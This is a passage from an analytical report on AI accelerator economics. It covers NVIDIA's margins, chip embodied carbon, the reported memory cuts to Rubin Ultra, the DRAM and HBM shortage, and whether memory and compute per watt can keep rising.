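The gap between price and manufacturing cost changes the case for running more silicon at a lower voltage. In the earlier example, two dies at 80% of normal voltage did 56% more work per watt than one fast die, but used 2.08 times as much silicon per watt. If accelerators make up a share *s* of a site's capital cost, and their price rises in proportion to their silicon, the site's cost per watt is multiplied by 1 + 1.08 × *s*. Compute per dollar improves if that multiplier is below 1.56, so *s* must be less than about 52%.

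Bernstein estimated that GPUs account for 39% of the capital cost of a Blackwell site. At that share, the slower design would cost 42% more per watt and do about 10% more work per dollar. The advantage is small because the buyer pays NVIDIA's full price for the second die.

A company that designs its own chips, such as Google, pays much closer to the manufacturing cost. At $750 per pair, the compute dies of a 1-gigawatt Rubin site cost about $0.2 billion, less than 1% of the total. Doubling them would hardly change the cost per watt, so nearly all of the 56% gain per watt would also be a gain per dollar. This exaggerates the benefit, because it treats all of the site's power as switching power in the dies. Packages with more dies also cost more to assemble, and faster processing is only useful if memory bandwidth keeps up. Still, Google has a stronger reason than NVIDIA's customers to put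 more logic silicon into each watt, though this doesn't extend to memory, which is expensive for everyone.

### NVIDIA's margin

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct cost of making a product. With a margin of 75%, the price is four times the cost. NVIDIA's gross margin was 71.1% for the financial year that ended in January 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). It was 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

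A large part of what customers spend on a data centre is therefore NVIDIA's profit. Bernstein estimated NVIDIA's gross profit at about 29% of the capital cost of a Blackwell site, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. If GPUs make up 39% of the capital cost and NVIDIA's gross margin is 70%, the share is only 27%, so Bernstein probably assumed a slightly higher margin or included some of NVIDIA's other products.

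Bernstein also considered chips designed for a single customer, such as Google's TPUs, and assumed that their suppliers earn margins of about 50%. If these chips cost as much to make as GPUs, they would take up about 23% of the original budget instead of 39%. The site would cost 16% less, and the same money would buy about 19% more racks. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives 19% for both the saving and the extra racks, but only the figure for racks agrees with this calculation. The silicon and power per rack are the same in both cases, so dollars per watt is a poor guide to whether NVIDIA's or Google's racks contain more hardware.

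Margins also determine how much of a rise in memory prices reaches the customer. Suppose a product costs $25 to make and sells for $100, and its parts then cost $5 more. The seller has three simple options.

| Response to a $5 rise in cost | New price | New margin |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the price | $100 | 70% |
| Add the $5 to the price | $105 | 71.4% |
| Keep the margin at 75% | $120 | 75% |

In August, Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief, forecast that memory prices would push the margin down to 71–72% around the end of 2026, and that it would settle at 72–73% in the following financial year as price increases take effect. That is closer to passing on only the extra cost than to raising prices enough to keep the old margin. If the forecast holds, customers will pay more for each watt, but not four dollars for each extra dollar of memory. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from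 Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Kress has also been interim chief executive since Huang resigned in November, so her successor could still choose a different pricing policy.

### Embodied carbon

Making chips also causes greenhouse gas emissions, mainly from the electricity and process gases that factories use. These embodied emissions measure the burden of manufacturing without including anyone's profit. Google's engineers calculate a chip's compute carbon intensity by adding its embodied emissions to those from running it, then dividing the total by the number of operations it performs. In a life-cycle assessment published in 2025, they found that this intensity fell by a factor of three from TPU v4i to Trillium, and that electricity during use caused over 70% of a TPU's lifetime emissions.

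Manufacturing therefore accounts for a larger share of carbon emissions than electricity does of cost, but it still isn't the main source. If it causes 30% of emissions and a new chip doubles both performance per watt and embodied carbon per watt, emissions per operation fall by 35%, entirely because the chip uses less electricity. If electricity were 90% cleaner, manufacturing would cause about 80% of the old chip's emissions, and the new chip would cut emissions per operation by less than 10%.

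Die counts give a rough estimate of how manufacturing emissions changed from TPU v5p to Ironwood. Per watt, Ironwood has about 12% more compute dies than TPU v5p, 25% fewer DRAM dies and 2.8 times the BF16 FLOPS. If emissions per die stayed the same, manufacturing emissions per unit of peak BF16 performance fell by 60% for logic and 73% for memory. The real fall was probably smaller for logic, because newer processes need more manufacturing steps and more energy per wafer.

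Embodied carbon per watt and capital cost per watt can also move in opposite directions. Rubin at 2.3 kW has about a third less total silicon per watt of chip power than Blackwell Ultra, but its capital cost per watt is higher. If each square millimetre of silicon caused the same emissions, Rubin's embodied carbon per watt would be about a third lower.

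## Can the growth continue?

Growth in content per watt can stall. The clearest example is Rubin Ultra, NVIDIA's next GPU. NVIDIA previewed it with 1 TB of HBM per package, but reports in August 2026 described test versions with as little as 192 GB, a third less than ordinary Rubin. The main cause is a DRAM shortage that memory makers and analysts expect to last through 2027. Memory bandwidth per watt could still rise, because a faster interface needs no extra DRAM.

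### What happened to Rubin Ultra's memory

In March 2026, NVIDIA showed a Rubin Ultra tray with four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E. By 2 June the market researcher TrendForce expected only 384 GB per GPU, according to DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). Reports emerged later that month that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die design. Wccftech relayed a rumour that the two-die version would keep 12-high stacks of HBM4E.

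Reports of shorter stacks began on 4 August, when TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) listed three alternatives that NVIDIA had started to evaluate: 8-high HBM4E, 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4. Two days later, The Information reported, citing three people with direct knowledge, that NVIDIA had tested at least three versions, some with less memory than it had announced. A Korean account of that report, 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, gives 192 and 256 GB for some of the samples. On 8 September, in the most recent report on the stack height, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, Wang (2026) wrote that NVIDIA was moving towards 8-high stacks.

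NVIDIA has not confirmed any of these versions. Its July statement about its roadmap responded to the reported Kyber delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Rubin Ultra is due in the second half of 2027, and in August its final specification and price were still undecided.

### Fewer dies or less memory per die?

Memory drops from 1 TB to 192 GB partly because the package is smaller and partly because there is less memory for each compute die. The table separates these two effects. It assumes that a two-die package has eight stacks, that each DRAM die holds 3 GB in HBM4 and 4 GB in HBM4E, and that each pair of compute dies draws 2.3 kW, like Rubin at its higher power setting.

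| Version of Rubin Ultra | Stacks | HBM per package | HBM per compute die | HBM per kW of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dies, as previewed | 16 | 1,024 GB | 256 GB | 223 GB |
| Two dies, 12-high HBM4E | 8 | 384 GB | 192 GB | 167 GB |
| Two dies, 12-high HBM4 (same as Rubin) | 8 | 288 GB | 144 GB | 125 GB |
| Two dies, 8-high HBM4E | 8 | 256 GB | 128 GB | 111 GB |
| Two dies, 8-high HBM4 | 8 | 192 GB | 96 GB | 83 GB |

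The assumptions about stacks and dies are probably right, because they reproduce the reported capacities of 384, 256 and 192 GB exactly. But they don't fit TrendForce's statement that 12-high HBM4E had been the baseline since 2025. Sixteen such stacks would hold 768 GB, so reaching 1 TB would require 16-high stacks or denser dies.

In the most extreme case, memory per package falls by a factor of 5.3. Halving the package accounts for a factor of two, but power roughly halves too, so memory per watt changes little. The remaining factor of 2.7 does reduce memory per watt. At 83 GB per kilowatt, Rubin Ultra would have less HBM capacity per watt than any of NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs since V100.

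The 192 GB version would have a third less memory than ordinary Rubin, but it would lose an even larger share of its room for users, because a model's weights take up the same space on both. LLaMA-3 70B's weights take up 70 GB in FP8, which leaves room for the KV caches of about 160 conversations of 4,096 tokens on ordinary Rubin and would leave room for about 90 on the 192 GB version.

A shorter memory stack need not have less bandwidth, because it has as many wires to the processor as a taller one. TrendForce believes NVIDIA's first priority for Rubin Ultra is a faster memory interface, and its second is a larger number of GPUs. It expects 14–16 Gb/s per pin if HBM4E is ready in time and 11–12 Gb/s with improved HBM4. Eight stacks would then provide 29–33 TB/s with HBM4E or 23–25 TB/s with improved HBM4, compared with the 19.2 TB/s listed on Rubin's current product page. At the same power,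 bandwidth per watt would rise by 17–71%, even if capacity per watt fell.

Shorter stacks also stretch a limited supply of DRAM. A package with eight 12-high stacks needs 96 DRAM dies and one with eight 8-high stacks needs 64, so the same supply of dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3–5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, or $24–44 per gigabyte. At those prices, removing 96 GB would save only $2,300–4,200 on a GPU that Bernstein prices at about $55,000 without its memory. Being able to sell 50% more GPUs is probably a stronger reason for shorter stacks than the rising memory costs that Wang's report stresses.

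### Why DRAM is short

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. DRAMeXchange's article gives TrendForce's estimates for the three largest DRAM makers. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM output in bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Wafers per gigabyte, relative to other DRAM | 2.5× | 2.9× | 2.9× |

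The ratio is close to the factor of three that Micron gives. If HBM's share of wafers rises from 22% to 30%, ordinary DRAM's share falls from 78% to 70%. The makers would then have to process 11% more wafers in total to keep the number of ordinary DRAM wafers constant.

Ordinary DRAM is currently more profitable than HBM. Its contract prices change every quarter, and TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a rise of 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026. HBM prices are mostly fixed for a year, so they lagged. From that quarter, a wafer of DRAM for 64 GB server modules earned more than a wafer of HBM. HBM takes about 2.9 times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so its price per gigabyte has to be about 2.9 times as high to earn the same revenue per wafer.

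Memory makers can therefore charge much more for HBM in 2027. In TrendForce News' *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026), analysts expect contract prices to rise by more than 50%, and the bank UBS expects a rise of about 79%. Industry sources quoted in Han's *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (2026) thought prices could more than double.

Ordinary DRAM prices are still rising, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast of a 10–15% rise in the fourth quarter of 2026. EconoTimes lists forecast quarterly rises for 2027 that shrink from 5–10% to 0–5% and compound to 8–31% over the year.

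The shortage also affects memory outside the package. In June, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had halved the low-power DRAM that serves the Vera processor on its Vera Rubin modules. TrendForce attributes the cut to suppliers' plans for 2027, which gave NVIDIA too little of this memory. By putting less on each module, NVIDIA can ship more modules.

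### How soon can supply catch up?

Memory capacity is growing more slowly than demand. 권 reports that SK hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years, or about 15% a year. TrendForce expects the industry's HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. Some of that growth has to come from wafers that would otherwise have been used for ordinary DRAM.

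The largest memory makers predict a long shortage. Samsung expects 2027 to be worse than 2026 and the shortage to last through 2028. It is moving 60–70% of its capacity into multi-year contracts (Chen (2026), *Samsung*). SK hynix's chief executive called 2027 the worst year, and in October the company said the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani (2026), *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). More than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is already under contract. Buyers typically get only 60–70% of the capacity they ask for, according to an industry estimate reported by 鲍 in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份*.

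These companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, because the fear encourages customers to sign long contracts at high prices. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order also have a reason to order more than they need, so unmet demand may be smaller than it looks.

On 25 November TrendForce lowered its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, which would still be 69% more than in 2026. 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) explains that some cloud companies had begun to cut orders for server memory, but others quickly took up the DRAM. Two days later TrendForce forecast that contract prices for all types of DRAM would start to fall in early 2028, as すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports. Ganglani notes that SK hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since their mid-year peak, amid fears that AI spending would slow.

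In an October report, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) cites industry sources who expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast of growing output, unless the sources meant only the DRAM left over for buyers without long-term contracts.

### Memory, packaging or logic: which runs out first?

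Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced (3–5 nm) logic wafers. It estimated how many of each chip the companies sold, then used die sizes, yields and memory capacities to calculate the wafers, packaging and HBM those chips required. It compared these totals with supply about 16 weeks before shipment for logic and eight weeks before for packaging and HBM, and repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

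Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks in 2025. AI chips' shares of the two are weak evidence for this on their own, because few other products use HBM or CoWoS packaging, so AI chips would account for most of both even in a glut. Their share of logic wafers is more informative. It suggests that accelerator makers could get many more advanced wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, although NVIDIA's supply of 3 nm wafers was already tight in 2026.

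Growth rates are a better guide to what will run out first in 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, CoWoS capacity rose almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. HBM supply is growing much more slowly, so memory is probably the tighter limit now. A company short of HBM has little reason to maximise memory per watt. It would rather spread the memory over more GPUs, as long as it can find customers with enough power to run them.

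### Roadmaps and projections

| Product or design | Status | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-reticle CoWoS package | Product, in volume production | For example, two large compute dies and eight HBM stacks |
| 9.5-reticle CoWoS package, 2027 | TSMC's plan as of April 2025 | Room for 12 or more HBM stacks |
| HBM4E | Samples | 48 GB per 12-high stack, up to 16 Gb/s per pin |
| AMD MI500, second half of 2027 | Plan, with rumoured details | Four dies and 12-high HBM4E |
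| NVIDIA Feynman, 2028 | Plan | Stacked dies and custom HBM |
| HBM5, 2029 | Projection | The generation after HBM4E |
| 15 kW package, mid-2030s | Projection by KAIST, a Korean research university | 32 HBM stacks |

TSMC's planned 9.5-reticle package would have been large enough for the four-die Rubin Ultra, which needed about 7.5–8 reticles. But a bigger package alone wouldn't solve the memory shortage.

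Ibarra and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Feynman as a completely new architecture and expect its 3D stacking to resemble that of AMD's MI300X. If NVIDIA, like AMD, puts cache and links in the lower dies, logic area per watt could rise again after falling for most of the past decade, but much of the added silicon would do no arithmetic. According to the news aggregator Particle News, NVIDIA also plans optical connections for its NVLink switches in 2028, which would link up to 576 or 1,152 GPU packages.

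KAIST's 15 kW package would have 32 memory stacks, but that is only 2.1 per kilowatt, compared with 3.5 for Rubin at its higher power setting and 5.7 for Blackwell Ultra. To match Rubin's HBM capacity per watt, each stack would have to hold 59 GB, which the HBM4 standard already allows. Matching Blackwell Ultra would take 97 GB per stack.

Long-range projections are mainly useful for showing what problems engineers would have to solve. The HBM4 to HBM8 roadmap that TechPowerUp describes has Rubin Ultra doubling Rubin's eight memory stacks to 16. That now looks unlikely, with the product due in only a year.

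Even short-term roadmaps have been unreliable for memory.

| Specification | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin's HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Rubin's HBM bandwidth | 13 TB/s, then 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Rubin's NVLink bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s |
| Rubin Ultra's HBM capacity | 1 TB | 192–384 GB in reports |
| Kyber rack | 2027 | 2028 in reports |

Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that NVIDIA lowered the two bandwidth figures in September without an announcement. The German site Hardwareluxx also reported the reductions (Schilling, 2026, *Für Vera Rubin*). Rubin's headline rate of 50 PFLOPS did not change. Still, 19.2 TB/s is 48% more than NVIDIA first advertised, so its bandwidth forecasts have been both too low and too high.

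The Kyber delay has a different cause. James reports that SemiAnalysis blamed problems with the rack's midplane, a large circuit board that connects its blades. Fitting more silicon per watt into a package is of little use if the rack isn't ready.

### If content per watt keeps rising

Memory per watt will rise in the next generation only if 12-high HBM4E passes validation in time and suppliers allocate enough wafers to it. In later generations, DRAM dies must keep getting denser, or designers must add dies without increasing power proportionally. To increase logic area per watt, designers would need to lower voltages or stack dies that draw little power.

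The 384 GB version of Rubin Ultra shows how this would affect compute per dollar, which is compute per watt divided by capital cost per watt. Bernstein's 1-gigawatt site has about 256,000 Rubin GPUs and costs $47.3 billion. At TrendForce's prices, adding 96 GB to every GPU would cost $0.6–1.1 billion, raising capital cost per watt by only 1–2%. If power stayed the same, HBM capacity per watt would rise by 33% and bandwidth per watt by 49–71%. Each dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much capacity and 1.5–1.7 times as much bandwidth.

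This assumes that customers pay only what the extra memory costs NVIDIA. If NVIDIA charged four times that cost, to keep a 75% margin, capital cost per watt would rise by 5–9%. Customers would still gain, as long as their work is limited by memory. The extra DRAM is cheap compared with the whole site, but NVIDIA may not be able to get it.

### If it levels off

Content per watt will level off if the DRAM shortage lasts into the next generation or if cooling limits how much can go into a package. It could fall if Rubin Ultra uses 8-high HBM4, which would give it a third less HBM per watt than Rubin. By the earlier calculation, removing 96 GB from each GPU would cut capital cost per watt by 1–2%, so each dollar would buy about 32% less memory capacity.

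Prices can rise even when the hardware stays the same. TrendForce News reports, citing Bloomberg, that NVIDIA plans to charge over 15% more for Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell servers in early 2027. Racks make up $32.3 billion of Bernstein's $47.3 billion capital cost, so a 15% increase would raise the cost per watt by about 10%. Compute per dollar would fall by 9%, while compute per watt would not change.

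Memory is taking up a growing share of cloud companies' spending. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would make up 47% of the major providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure may now be too high, because TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for both kinds of memory. That figure is also nearly double the 35% of a Rubin rack's price that Bernstein attributes to memory and storage. The gap is surprisingly large because, although cloud companies also buy ordinary servers and storage, their budgets have to cover buildings and power equipment too.

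Better software could still make computing cheaper. In the DeepSeek R1 tests that Ibarra and colleagues analyse, newer software appears to have cut the first Blackwell's cost per token at 200 tokens per second by about 40% in roughly a year, with no change in silicon, memory or power rating.

Narrower formats can also make up for a lack of memory. Rubin's tensor cores support weights stored as three-bit codes. Each code selects one of eight values from a small table that 512 weights share, so a weight takes 3.125 bits on average. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, would take up 1,094 GB in this format, compared with 1,488 GB in a common four-bit format. The three-bit version would fit on six packages with 192 GB of memory each, while the four-bit version would need six with 288 GB each.

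This helps only with weights, because the KV caches would stay the same size. It is also unclear how much accuracy a model loses. NVFP4 uses a separate scale for every 16 weights, so it may represent unusual groups of weights better than one table shared by 512 weights can.

### If it moves outside the package

Memory could also grow outside the package, in shared pools of DRAM, flash storage or accelerators joined by optical links. HBM per watt of chip power might then fall while total memory per watt of site power rises. This works only if software can identify data that isn't needed immediately and moving the data doesn't take too much power.

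Inactive conversations are the easiest case for saving energy by storing data instead of recomputing it. In January, NVIDIA (2026) announced a storage platform for inference context, which includes the KV caches that a model would otherwise have to rebuild. For a 131,072-token conversation with LLaMA-3 70B, prefill takes about 18 quadrillion operations for the weights alone. At 1 pJ per operation, rebuilding the cache takes about 18,000 joules. Moving the stored 43 GB cache over a link at 5 pJ per bit takes about 2 joules, plus the energy to read it from storage.

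Data that the chip reads for every token is much harder to move out. Carrying Rubin's full 19.2 TB/s over such a link would take about 770 W, a third of the chip's maximum power. At 1 pJ per bit, it would take about 150 W. NVIDIA says its optical Ethernet switches are five times as power-efficient as conventional ones, but that claim doesn't cover links to memory, which also need very low latency.

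Flash may soon become cheaper relative to DRAM. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects flash prices to decline from the second quarter of 2027, while DRAM stays in short supply. But some industry sources quoted by 鲍 expected strong demand for data-centre drives to keep flash scarce into 2028.

Bernstein's Rubin site includes $4.6 billion of storage, and the rest of the site costs $42.7 billion. Assuming the storage draws little power, the cost identity implies that it must raise the site's output by at least 11% to pay for itself. If flash prices halved, a gain of about 5% would be enough. A service with many long, interrupted conversations could plausibly achieve that, but one that answers short, unrelated questions would have few caches worth keeping.

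A pool of ordinary DRAM would still compete with HBM for wafers, but each wafer would provide more memory. At TrendForce's ratio, the wafers needed for 96 GB of HBM could provide about 275 GB of ordinary DRAM. Several accelerators could share that memory, as in Microsoft Research's FengHuang proposal, so none of it would sit unused while another chip ran short. Each accelerator would still need enough HBM for the data it reads constantly.
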